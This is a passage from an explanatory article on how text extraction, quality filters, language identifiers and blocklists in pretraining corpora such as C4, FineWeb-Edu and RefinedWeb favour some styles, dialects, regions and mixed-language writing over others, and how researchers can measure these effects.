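| Method | Fry the leeks in butter. Add the stock and simmer for twenty minutes. | kept | kept |
| Caption | My nan's old soup pot | kept | dropped |
| Comment | I made this last night and we loved it! | kept | dropped |
| Footer | Privacy policy | kept | dropped |

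The first method yields 43 words, three of them in the first person ("my", "I" and "we"), or about 7 per 100. The second yields 15 words, none in the first person. It also drops the ingredients, so someone studying where cooks put them in a recipe would find none here. But on a site with 1,000 pages, the first method counts the navigation menu 1,000 times, although someone wrote it only once.

A filter can change the result again. Baack mentions a common rule that keeps only lines ending in a punctuation mark. The rule would reduce the full text of this page to the method and the comment, which together have 22 words, two of them in the first person. That is a rate of 9 per 100, higher than on the full page.

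Which parts of a page to include depends on the population being studied. A study of how cooks write recipes should include the table and the caption but not the comment, which a reader wrote, while a study of everything people write on recipe pages should include all three. Because Common Crawl keeps the HTML, a researcher can run two extraction tools on the same pages and see whether a regularity appears in both outputs. The same check works for layout changes, such as the extra blank lines in DCLM-Baseline.

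### Comparing lost pages with live ones

A similar comparison can test for the effect of page loss. The researcher draws a random sample of pages from one old crawl, say spring 2013, and checks which addresses still work. She should sample the crawl itself rather than a deduplicated corpus, since deduplication across many years can leave mostly poor text from the oldest crawls. She uses the 2013 copy of every page, even those still live, because their owners may have rewritten them since, and extracts all the text with the same tool. Then she compares the lost and live pages on a few measures chosen in advance, such as first-person pronouns, contractions and sentence length.

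Suppose 45% of the lost pages contain a contraction and 30% of the live ones do. If 38% of the pages are lost, the share in the whole sample is 0.38 × 45% + 0.62 × 30%, or about 36%. Looking only at live pages would underestimate the share by about six points. Sorting the pages by kind of site would show whether informal sites had closed or whether informal pages had also disappeared from sites that survived. Researchers should treat each site as a unit when calculating the margin of error, since pages on one site often share a style and vanish together.

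The comparison covers only pages that Common Crawl collected. Lawenda used a random sample from the official register of Slovak domains to measure part of what such archives miss. Among reachable sites, 4.78% of those absent from recent crawls opted out of AI training, compared with 2.94% of those present, and the difference came from sites that block Common Crawl. Researchers can use a register to find such missing sites only while the sites are still online.

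## Which styles quality filters keep

After a crawler saves a page and an extraction tool turns it into text, the page must still pass the quality filters. "Quality" means whatever a filter's builders chose to measure, from the number of words to a language model's rating of whether the page would be useful in a school. Any of these measures can favor a style of writing, often unintentionally.

### Rules and perplexity

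The simplest filters are rules like those DeepMind wrote for Gopher, a 2021 language model. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of three to ten characters. It must contain at least two of eight very common words ("the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with"). It fails if it has more than one hash sign or ellipsis for every ten words, or if more than 30% of its lines repeat an earlier line.

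These rules remove a lot of junk, such as strings of search keywords, but they also remove some writing. If a song has three four-line verses, each followed by the same four-line chorus, eight of its 24 lines (33%) repeat earlier ones, so it fails the limit on repeated lines. Songwriters repeat choruses by convention, and a corpus filtered this way would make that convention look rarer than it is.

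A perplexity filter scores a page by how well a language model predicts it. CCNet, a pipeline that Facebook researchers published in 2019, used a small model trained on Wikipedia in the page's language. If the model gives the N tokens of a page the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the page's perplexity is

(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N).

CCNet sorts the pages in each language into thirds by their perplexity under a language model trained on Wikipedia. A corpus builder can keep only the third with the lowest perplexity, which is the text the model predicts best. Four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/2 have a perplexity of 4. If the writer replaces one word with slang that the model gives a probability of 1/2048 instead of 1/8, the perplexity rises to 16. Slang, dialogue and personal stories are therefore likely to score badly, however well written they are.

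*Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a perplexity filter that uses a small model trained on the corpus itself rather than on Wikipedia. The filter discards the texts whose perplexity is farthest from the median, in either direction. It therefore removes texts that are unusual for the corpus, whether or not they resemble an encyclopedia.

Seo and colleagues propose a faster substitute for perplexity filtering that uses only how common each token is. Function words such as "the" and "is" are very common, content words such as "president" are rarer, and well-formed prose mixes the two in fairly steady proportions. Their filter computes the average and spread of the log token frequencies in each text, then discards the outliers. On six billion tokens this took a quarter of an hour, compared with 216 GPU-hours for the perplexity filter. The outliers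 include lists of nouns without any sentences, which may be spam but could also be lists people wrote for ordinary purposes, such as packing.

Seo and colleagues also mixed Chinese text into an English corpus and flagged the 10% of texts with the most extreme average frequencies. The filter flagged nearly all of the Chinese when there was one part Chinese to a hundred parts English, but with more than twenty parts to a hundred, it flagged Chinese about as often as a random filter would. The rate fell because Chinese was more common, not because it was better written. They count the removal of rare Chinese text as an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from a handful of examples. But such a filter can shrink an already small minority of texts, and it might do the same to a dialect with its own spellings.

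### Learning quality from examples

A classifier learns to distinguish examples of good text from other text. For GPT-3, OpenAI used curated text, including Wikipedia and books, as the good examples and random Common Crawl pages as the comparison. The classifier was a logistic regression. It counted the words and short phrases on a page, multiplied each count by a weight and added the results to get a total t. It then turned t into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Training adjusted the weights so that the good examples scored near 1 and the random pages near 0.

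This classifier's training data didn't mark which of the random pages were bad. If the word "I" is more common on the random pages than in the good examples, it will tend to get a negative weight, even though plenty of good writing contains it.

FineWeb-Edu's classifier was instead trained to reproduce Llama 3's ratings of pages for their value in teaching schoolchildren. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the rating prompt. A page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements. The third point is for coherent text that introduces key concepts from school curricula and might resemble the opening of a textbook. The fourth is for a clear and consistent writing style and content that isn't too advanced for grade school. Style is therefore part of the rating, although the prompt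 doesn't require impersonal prose. The classifier takes in at most 512 tokens, somewhat under 400 words, so a long page's score may depend on how it begins.

### The school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter to find out whose writing it favored. They trained their version on 240 million words of good examples and another 240 million words from Common Crawl. The good examples came in equal parts from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and OpenWebText, which imitates OpenAI's set of web pages popular on Reddit. The classifier told the two kinds of text apart 91.7% of the time. In OpenWebText, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and most of the largest suppliers were British and American news outlets.

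They then scored about 910,000 articles that 1,410 US high-school newspapers published online between 2010 and 2019. School newspapers suit the question because students everywhere write roughly the same kinds of article, and a school's address gives some indication of how wealthy and educated the people around it are. They used a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces to separate topic from style, estimating how the score changes with one feature when the others stay the same.

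| Feature of the opinion piece | Change in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| About Trump and the election instead of food | +35 |
| About sport instead of food | +25 |
| Twice as long | +9 |
| Contains a first- or second-person pronoun | −5 |
| Contains a third-person pronoun | no clear effect |

Topic made far more difference to scores than pronouns did, and doubling the length of a student's first-person piece would raise its score by more than the pronouns lowered it. All the features together accounted for about a third of the variation in scores.

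The effect of a five-point drop depends on how OpenAI used the scores. It kept pages partly at random instead of applying a fixed cutoff, so low-scoring pages still had a chance. A page with score s was kept with probability (2 − s)⁻⁹, which is 2.6% at a score of 0.50 and 1.9% at 0.45. Pages with these pronouns would therefore survive at about three quarters of the rate of similar pages without them. If 60% of pages had such a pronoun before filtering, about 53% would afterwards. This estimate is rough, because the five points are an average for student opinion pieces and the rebuilt classifier may not match the original. Still, it suggests that the pronoun effect alone would not make first-person writing look rare.

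A second regression compared the average scores of 968 schools. Scores were about 7 points lower in wholly rural counties than in wholly urban ones. They rose by about 1 point with each 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with a college degree, each doubling of home values and each quadrupling of school size. By these estimates, a school in a wholly urban county would score about 13 points higher than one in a wholly rural county if it had sixteen times as many students, homes in its neighborhood were worth four times as much, and the share of adults there with a college degree was 34 percentage points higher.

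But the R² was only 0.14, so these facts account for 14% of the variation between schools, and a newspaper's ZIP code doesn't predict its score well. The regression also leaves out topic. If rural students wrote more about school events and less about national politics, they could score lower without any difference in their English. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the filter carries a "language ideology", a sociolinguistic term for often unspoken beliefs about which language is better. That seems a fair description of the choice of examples, but the school scores don't show how much of the gap comes from language.

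Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the filter also gives higher scores to text that is good by three other standards, including factual reliability and literary prizes. They found no significant difference in scores between about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prizewinning non-fiction and novels, and lower than fan fiction.

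The third standard was the grades on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Filter scores were barely related to grades (a correlation of 0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored about 69 points above essays on whether group travel is best. On the same question, highly graded essays scored less than 8 points above poorly graded ones. The travel question tends to bring out personal experiences. A filter can therefore remove a lot of personal writing because of its topics, even if the pronouns themselves lower scores only a little.

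### When good text means a chatbot's answer

Filtered corpora have a reputation for being encyclopedic because some filters favor text that resembles Wikipedia. Many newer filters use other examples of good text. DCLM-Baseline's classifier learned from Reddit explanations and from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of questions and answers written largely by language models. The classifier behind MiniCPM4, an open Chinese model, learned from the same two sources, along with school materials, selected web pages and textbook-style text written by language models. Its developers then retrained it in rounds on pages that earlier versions had sorted, which could strengthen any preference in the original examples.

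Like the chatbot conversations among the good examples for Dolma 3's classifier, these sources could give a base model some of an assistant's habits before any post-training. A page that poses a question, answers it in numbered steps and ends with general advice might score higher than an equally informative argument between two gardeners. Measuring the size of the effect would require comparing the pages before and after the filter.

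Changing a quality filter's good examples can reverse its preference for longer or shorter texts. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter gave longer texts higher scores. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that gave shorter texts higher scores. Its good examples came from OpenOrca, a collection of answers written by language models. These were shorter than the web pages in the comparison set, so the classifier had learned to use length to tell them apart. The preference disappeared only when the comparison pages were as short as the good examples. If explanations are brief in one corpus and long in another, the builders' choice of examples may be the reason.

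### What filtering improves

Developers have good reason to filter, because a random web page may be spam, an advertisement or a broken menu, and training on a token of spam takes as much compute as training on a token of clear explanation. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on the filtered dataset FineWeb-Edu matched models trained on 350 billion tokens of raw English, using a tenth as many tokens.

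In their French experiments, they trained models with a billion parameters on 103 billion tokens each and averaged accuracy over eight tests. Without a quality filter, the average was 39.5%. Filtering with a classifier trained on French examples, which kept the top 10% of the text, raised it to 40.9%, and filtering with a multilingual classifier that kept 15% raised it to 42.1%. Retraining a classifier on a different random sample could shift the French average by 0.8 points, so the smaller gain, 1.4 points, is not far above chance variation.

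The multilingual classifier did worse when it kept only 10% (40.6%), and Turki and colleagues infer that strict filtering can discard useful text. The classifier trained on French examples helped on average, but it lowered accuracy from 48.8% to 47.5% on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible ending for a passage.

It would be natural to suppose that these gains come from making a corpus more like the good examples. Nait Saada and colleagues explain why that need not be so. Let g(x) be how common texts like x are among the good examples, and w(x) how common they are on the web. The best possible classifier, trained on equal numbers of both, gives x the score

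s(x) = g(x) / (g(x) + w(x)).

The score depends only on the ratio of a kind of text's share of the good examples to its share of the web. Suppose one kind makes up 4% of the good examples and 4% of the web, while another makes up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. The first scores 0.5 and the second 0.91, although the first is four times as common among the good examples. The filter selects what distinguishes the good examples from the web and can discard what the two have in common, so the resulting corpus may exaggerate the examples' distinctive features.

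Their experiments fit this account. They filtered a large web corpus using several sets of good examples and trained models on the highest-scoring parts. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on school science questions, but beyond some point it usually made the models worse at predicting the good examples. With OpenOrca and one other set, strict filtering could make these predictions worse than no filtering. Predictions improved steadily with stricter filtering only for the good examples least like the web.

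In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues built a large set of good examples from the 20% of web text that scored as most similar to OpenOrca. A model trained on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the set to train a second classifier and kept the 1% of web text that it scored highest. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8%, so a filter can select text that trains a better model than the filter's own examples do, at least as measured by a benchmark.

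They also asked whether the scores measure quality in any general sense. If they did, training on clean text should help a model predict dirtier text, because clean text is easier to learn from. That mostly happened when they made text dirty by shuffling the tokens in some of the documents, but not consistently when they sorted web pages by classifier score. They suggest that the scores have more to do with similarity of style or subject. High-scoring pages therefore differ from the pages the filter rejects in more than how clean they are.

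Developers who choose text by benchmark results are in effect choosing between registers, the varieties of language tied to situations of use. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Register Always Matters*. They automatically sorted English web text into registers, trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each, and averaged each model's accuracy over nine tests.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
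|---|---|
| Best mixture (instructions, descriptions and opinion) | 47.5% |
| FineWeb | 46.6% |
| All registers, as found in the source corpus | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

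The model trained on news did poorly overall, although news sites had supplied many of the good examples for the GPT-3 filter. The model trained on opinion did surprisingly well. The one trained on instructions was among the best at questions about physical tasks, and the one trained on narrative did well on questions about social situations but was barely better than guessing on hard science questions.

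Adding forum discussions to one of the best mixtures lowered the average score from 47.2% to 46.4%. A developer who followed these results would include plenty of instructions and leave out the forums, although the source corpus held about three times as much forum discussion as how-to text. That would be reasonable for these tests, but Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that none of them measures poetic ability, which one would expect a model to learn from lyrics. The tests also don't measure whether a model can write a believable forum post or uses "I" about as often as people do.

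### One filter for many languages

Turki and colleagues built their filters for languages that have too few good examples of their own. They used XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on about a hundred languages, to turn each text into a list of 768 numbers. They then trained a small network to use these numbers to tell good examples from random web pages. The good examples included conversations between people and GPT-4, instructions with answers, and material based on Wikipedia.

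A classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages in nearly the same order as one trained on French, with a rank correlation of 0.88. A French model trained on the pages the Nordic classifier selected averaged 41.5%, slightly above the 40.9% for the French classifier's selection. The Nordic classifier may recognize coherent, informative text in any language, but Turki and colleagues can't rule out that it recognizes formatting, such as the layout of Wikipedia articles or the templates of instruction data.

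Quality filters can mislead anyone who compares languages. If one classifier, or several trained on similar examples, selected the texts in a French, a Spanish and a Chinese corpus, that selection could explain why all three share an orderly, explanatory style. A linguist who overlooked this might conclude that web writers around the world have come to share a convention.

Builders can also add criteria that the GPT-3 filter lacked. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a group of English and French models, describes a classifier that rates pages as low, medium or high quality, partly by their factual accuracy and use of credible sources. The classifier learned from a language model's ratings, so it may have learned what well-sourced pages look like rather than which pages are accurate. Scoring articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets, as Gururangan and colleagues did, would help determine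 whether it did.

### Testing a filter with matched texts

To find out whether a filter favors a style, a researcher needs pairs of texts with the same content in different styles. Comparing the impersonal pages the filter keeps with the personal ones it rejects isn't enough, because those pages will also differ in subject, and *AboutMe* found that some quality filters act largely as topic filters.

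Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model, Qwen 2.5, rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add nothing and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia. One page was a chatty first-person review of a chocolate tea. In the rewrite, the reviewer became "a user" who had recently prepared a cup, and the FineWeb-Edu score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, although the text was no more educational.

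Rewriting raised the average FineWeb-Edu score across all pages only from 1.19 to 1.49, but the effect on the corpus depends on how many pages cross the cutoff. With a cutoff of 3, about 6% of the pages failed in their original form and passed after rewriting (about 7% in the abstract). That would be a large increase, since FineWeb-Edu holds less than a tenth of the text in FineWeb. With a cutoff of 4, the figure was only about 1%. The same preference for encyclopedic style can have a large or small effect on a corpus, depending on the cutoff.

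Part of this preference may come from the ratings used to train the classifiers. Students who rated 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's prompt scored them 0.77 points lower on average than Llama 3.1 did. The comparison doesn't show how inflated ratings are in general, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting.

The pairs may also differ in more than style. In one published example, a lesson on binary code, the rewritten version ends with a new sentence recommending the resource to educators. Qwen also wrote all the rewrites, so the classifiers may have responded to something in its prose other than its similarity to Wikipedia. A researcher could check this by having Qwen rewrite each page a second time in a casual, personal style. If both rewrites score higher than the original, the classifiers favor, at least in part, text that a model has rewritten.

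She should also apply the filter exactly as the corpus builders did, including any limit on how much of the page the classifier reads and any rounding of scores. The rewritten tea review, with a raw score of 2.76, fails a cutoff of 3 but passes if the builders round scores to the nearest whole number.

Here is how the results might look for 1,000 recipes, each in a first-person and an impersonal version (the numbers are invented).

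| | Impersonal version kept | Impersonal version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First-person version kept | 40 | 10 |
| First-person version rejected | 50 | 900 |

The filter keeps 5% of the first-person versions and 9% of the impersonal ones. Only the 60 pairs with different outcomes are evidence about the effect of style. The filter kept the impersonal version in 50 of them and the first-person version in 10, a split that is very unlikely to be chance. If 60% of recipes were in the first person before filtering and otherwise resembled the rest, filtering would reduce their share to about 45%.

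Real first-person recipes may also be shorter or include more family history, in which case the filter could keep well under 5% of them. To correct a count from a filtered corpus, a researcher needs the retention rates of real pages, which she can estimate by running the filter on a sample of its input. Matched texts help explain why those rates differ. For example, if fluent speakers wrote the versions, they could show whether African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use, is scarce in FineWeb-Edu because of its grammar or because of the subjects of the pages it appears on.

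## Which writing language identification discards

A page can be written entirely in English and still fail a corpus builder's check for English. The check usually comes before any quality classifier, so the pages that fail it never get a quality score.

### How an identifier scores a page

A language identifier uses short sequences of characters, such as "ing", which is common in English, and "sch", which is common in German. The program learns from sample texts how strongly each sequence indicates each language. It then combines the evidence from the whole page into one score per language, and the scores add up to 1. The corpus builder sets a cutoff for English and discards every page that scores lower.

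Some language identifiers, including the popular open-source langid.py, multiply the evidence together. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, quote a tweet that langid.py labelled Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. The tweet repeats "af", an online abbreviation used for emphasis that is also the Danish word for "of". Suppose each "af" makes Danish five times as likely relative to English. Six of them multiply the odds by 5⁶, or 15,625, so the odds are more than 1,500 to 1 for Danish even if everything else in the tweet favors English by ten to one.

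fastText, another common identifier, averages the evidence over the page. A page with some foreign paragraphs therefore tends to get a middling score, although a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% of the page is in English. *AboutMe* lists the cutoffs that several corpora use (The Pile is an open corpus from 2020).

| Corpus | Identifier | Cutoff for English |
|---|---|---|
| CCNet | fastText | 0.50 |
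| RefinedWeb | fastText | 0.65 |
| The Pile | CLD2 | 0.50 |
| C4 | langdetect | 0.99 |

A potter in Japan might describe her work in English on a web page with two paragraphs about firing clay, a list of bowls with Japanese names in Latin letters, and her address. If fastText gives the page a score of 0.60, the page passes CCNet's cutoff but fails RefinedWeb's.

The names lower her score because they contain sequences that are rare in English. The list lowers it too, since it has few words like "the" and "which" that mark a text as English. Dialect spelling can also lower a score, as when a writer spells "then" as "den", a common Danish word.

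*CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) measured how much four language identifiers depend on ordinary spelling by automatically altering text that they had recognized almost perfectly. Three of the four recognized no English with spaces between the letters, and three recognized no Russian in Latin letters. Swapping letters for digits, as in "n00b", reduced recognition much less. Because the changes were artificial, the failure rates don't show how often identifiers discard real writers' pages for these reasons.

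### Whose websites the filters remove

For *AboutMe*, Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page from Common Crawl snapshots of 2020 to 2023. They used the about pages to sort the sites by topic and by whether each belonged to a person or an organisation, and to extract the owner's occupation and country where possible. Then they ran ten filters on a random page from each site: four language identifiers, Gopher's rules, CCNet's perplexity filter and four quality classifiers trained on different examples of good text.

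Gopher's rules, which have their own thresholds, removed about 28% of the pages. For the other filters, the researchers removed roughly the lowest-scoring tenth, or somewhat less where many scores were tied.

| Filter | Topic removed most | Occupation removed most |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | Fashion (21%) | Lighting designer (19%) |
| CLD2 | Equipment and production (13%) | Laureate (13%) |
| CLD3 | Fashion (19%) | Lighting designer (24%) |
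| langdetect | Online shops (11%) | Production designer (11%) |
| Gopher's rules | Fashion (47%) | Jewelry designer (42%) |
| Perplexity under a Wikipedia model | Fashion (24%) | Jewelry designer (17%) |
| Classifier: Wikipedia, web pages and books | Homes (21%) | Home inspector (33%) |
| Classifier: pages linked from Reddit | Real estate (20%) | Home inspector (31%) |
| Classifier: pages cited in Wikipedia | Blogs (21%) | Quilter (25%) |
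| Classifier: Wikipedia | Cleaning and repair (22%) | Wedding planner (21%) |

The four identifiers ranked topics in much the same order. Lucy and colleagues read samples from the topics that lost the most pages. The pages with low English scores listed product names or specifications and had probably consisted largely of pictures. CCNet's perplexity filter ranked topics much as fastText did (a correlation of 0.86). Its ranking was less like that of the classifier trained on Wikipedia (0.38), even though CCNet's model was also trained on Wikipedia. A perplexity filter may therefore act partly as a second check for English.

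The quality classifiers favored the subjects of the examples of good text they were trained on. If only the top-scoring tenth of pages were kept, the classifier trained on Reddit links would keep 32% of news and media pages, the one trained on Wikipedia would keep 26% of research and university pages, and the one trained on GPT-3's mixture of examples would keep 38% of correspondents' pages. More prestigious occupations scored slightly higher on all five model-based quality filters, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.23. The language identifiers' scores had no significant relation to prestige or pay.

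The filters generally favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages, which surprised Lucy and colleagues because organisations may have more resources for editing. Gopher's rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. Topic explains part of the difference, since organisations run most of the online shops, but nearly all the filters also favoured individuals within the same topic. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

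This effect depends on the cutoff. Individuals owned 25% of the sites, and removing the lowest tenth by fastText score barely changed their share of the pages. Keeping only the highest tenth raised that share to 42%. Someone comparing two corpora with different cutoffs could mistake the effect of the cutoff for a difference in who writes on the web.

CLD2 removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. The regional mix of the corpus changed by much less than that, because CLD2 removed only about 5% of all pages. If it had removed 9.6% of Eastern Asian pages and 4% of Northern European ones, for example, it would have kept 90.4% and 96%, and the number of Eastern Asian pages for each Northern European one would have fallen by about 6%. The researchers used a cutoff of 0.99, far stricter than The Pile's 0.50.

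Topic explains some of the regional gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were about equipment and production. But in regressions that controlled for topic, page length and other features, Asia still had the most negative coefficient of any continental region for all four identifiers. With fastText, Asian pages scored 0.15 standard deviations below otherwise similar African pages. Doubling the length of a page raised its score by 0.21 standard deviations, so an Asian page would have had to be about two thirds longer to score the same as an African one.

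Regions with lower English scores had more paragraphs that the identifiers labelled as non-English. Some of these were in another language, such as Polish in Eastern Europe, but others were English paragraphs full of local names.

The study's main limitation is that every page had already passed one English filter, fastText with a cutoff of 0.50, so the study can't show how many English pages score below 0.50 or who wrote them. If that filter also rejected Asian pages more often, the study probably understates the regional gap. A tenth of the pages scored below 0.68, which suggests that RefinedWeb's stricter cutoff of 0.65 would remove somewhat under a tenth of them.

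The sample also leaves out sites without an about page. The researchers tested each filter alone, but in practice a page has to pass several. They did not try to infer race or gender.

### African American Language on Twitter

Blodgett and O'Connor tested whether language identifiers recognize African American Language (AAL) as English. From tweets posted in 2013, they selected those whose words were typical of African American or white neighborhoods, according to a statistical model that linked words to the census demographics of where the tweets were sent. The first group contains many features of AAL, but not every tweet in it is AAL. An earlier test, in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), had used only 200 tweets. The new one used 20,000, with equal numbers from each group within each of four length ranges. Nearly all were in English, so an accurate identifier should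 have scored close to 100% on both groups.

| Identifier | Up to 5 words: African American | Up to 5 words: white | Over 15 words: African American | Over 15 words: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% | 70.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| IBM Watson | 62.8% | 77.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% | 94.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Twitter | 54.0% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 95.1% |

For every identifier except langid.py, the gap was largest for the shortest tweets, which made up 42% of the African American group's tweets in the full collection. Keeping only the short tweets that Twitter labelled English would have made that group's opinions look 27% rarer, relative to the white group's, than they were.

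These results are old and may not carry over to web pages. Most pages in a corpus are far longer than 15 words, and above that length the gaps were under four points, with one in the opposite direction. But Blodgett and O'Connor counted a tweet as correct whenever the identifier chose English, whatever its score. A long page in AAL could score highest for English and still fall below a cutoff of 0.65.

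### Recent tests on web text

More recent evaluations cover many languages but reveal little about dialects of English. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers label lines of web text in 109 languages and ran eight identifiers on them. They measured accuracy by F1, which is high only if an identifier finds most of the text in a language and is usually right when it names that language. GlotLID, which covers about 2,000 languages, averaged 96.5 out of 100 on professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on the web lines, counting only languages it covers. A version of fastText fell from 92.2 to 72.6.

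The two tests cover different sets of languages, so web text may not account for the whole drop. The researchers also used existing identifiers to find most of the lines, so text that no identifier recognizes is missing. The test can't show how much English a filter loses, because they removed most lines that looked English.

Informal text causes trouble too. In *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025), GlotLID's score fell from 93.3 on translated sentences to 71.8 on tweets.

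*ConLID* (2025) reports that when language identifiers mislabel text, they usually assign it to a language with more training text. Tichý and Libovický collected sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Galician, a closely related language of Spain, and GlotLID labelled 97% of them Portuguese. A Galician corpus filtered sentence by sentence with GlotLID would lose most of the sentences that the two languages share. A linguist using that corpus might then conclude that Galician writing differs more from Portuguese than it does.

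Language identifiers don't always favour the larger language. Of the sentences that were correct in both Czech and Slovak, OpenLID labelled 91% Czech, but fastText labelled 62% Slovak, the smaller language.

### Why code-switching looks rare

Many bilingual people mix languages within a conversation, a page or a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Most language identifiers are designed for text in a single language. Ojo and colleagues tested identifiers on code-switched sentences, using each identifier's two highest-scoring languages. The best result for any language pair was for Basque and Spanish, where both languages were right in 16% of sentences. For Chinese and English, no identifier in their table reached 1%. In roughly half of the sentences, the identifiers found only one of the two languages, often English.

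A page split evenly between English and Spanish might score 0.50 for each. A cutoff of 0.65 for both languages would then exclude it from both the English and the Spanish corpus. Because low confidence is a good sign of mixing, *EuskañolDS* (2025) used it to find Basque–Spanish code-switching, by selecting texts that scored below 0.90 and had those two languages as their labels.

Some corpus builders deliberately remove text that mixes languages. *KidLM* (2024), a project on language models for children, kept only sentences with an English score of at least 0.9 to exclude such mixing. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) removed about 48 million code-switched sentences from its Indonesian data to obtain single-language text.

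Published corpora contain little mixed text. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, examined English, German, Spanish and French text from FineWeb-Edu and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb2. About 2% of the text came from documents that combined English with another language. They classed 72% of these documents as code-switching, but they counted articles with foreign quotations or terms in that category.

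*Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports Chinese mixed with English in 0.4% of FineWeb-Edu documents and in 51.2% of documents in a comparable Chinese corpus. Much of the difference may reflect how people write, because Chinese writers often leave names such as "Microsoft" in English.

Both counts come from corpora that had already been filtered by language identification, so neither shows how common mixing was beforehand. Suppose a fifth of the posts by Nigerian food bloggers mix English and Yoruba, and the rest are entirely in English. If a filter keeps 30% of the mixed posts and 94% of the English ones, about 7% of the kept posts will be mixed. A researcher might conclude that these bloggers keep their languages apart by convention, and a model trained on the corpus would learn to write as if they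 did.

Careless counting can also make mixing look too common. *Loanword or Switch?* (2026) describes a rule that flagged Telegram messages from Kazakhstan as mixed if they contained both Kazakh-specific and Russian-specific letters. It flagged 27,628 of 241,576 messages, but a manual check found only 460 real switches. Many of the others contained Russian loanwords that are ordinary words in Kazakh. A model trained to tell loanwords from switches labelled 4.9% of a larger collection as mixed. Comparing rates of code-switching therefore requires first deciding what counts as a loanword.

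### Testing an identifier

To find out what a language identifier removed, a researcher needs the pages from before it ran. She should score each paragraph separately, because two pages can score 0.60 for different reasons. Every paragraph on the potter's page might score about 0.60 because of the Japanese names. Another page might have six paragraphs at 0.97 and four at 0.05 because its writer alternates between languages.

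Shao and colleagues used a similar method to find mixed documents. They scored each sentence, averaged the scores with more weight for longer sentences, and rescaled the averages for the two languages to add up to 1. If P is the resulting share for each language, the document's entropy is

H = −Σ P log P.

A document in one language has an entropy of zero. They flagged documents above 0.1, which with natural logarithms means roughly 2% of the text appears to be in the second language. This picked out 5% of the corpus, and a large language model confirmed that about two fifths of those documents were bilingual. Entropy alone would not separate the potter's page from the alternating one, because their averages are the same. The researcher should also look at the individual paragraph scores.

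She should then read a random sample of the rejected pages with people who know the languages and dialects involved. They can sort the pages into English, mixed, another language, and text that isn't really prose, such as a parts list. They shouldn't see the identifier's scores while sorting.

The rejected pages alone don't give error rates. If 30 of 100 wrongly rejected pages come from Singapore, that could be a small or large share of Singapore's English pages. For each variety of English, she needs to take a sample that no identifier has filtered, then measure the share of its English pages that the filter rejects. She could choose sites for the sample by country domain or by known authors. She should compare pages of similar length and topic, since both affect the score. She should also use the builder's own text extraction tool, because a Japanese menu left at the top of an English page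 could push it below the cutoff.

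## What blocklists and toxicity filters remove

Corpus builders remove offensive text because a model trained on abuse tends to produce it. They mainly use lists of banned words and toxicity classifiers, which are models trained on people's judgments of what is offensive. These filters can remove a web page for a single swear word, even if the page passed every check for language and quality. Whether a word offends depends on who says it, to whom and why, but the text of a page often doesn't include that information.

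### Banned words

C4 excludes every page that contained an entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, report that the list was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. Blocking a harmless phrase matters more in a corpus, because it removes the whole page rather than one suggestion.

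The blocklist doesn't distinguish a linguist's history of a slur from the same slur shouted at a neighbor, or a clinic's advice on safe sex from pornography. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics, though some of those pages may have been offensive in other ways.

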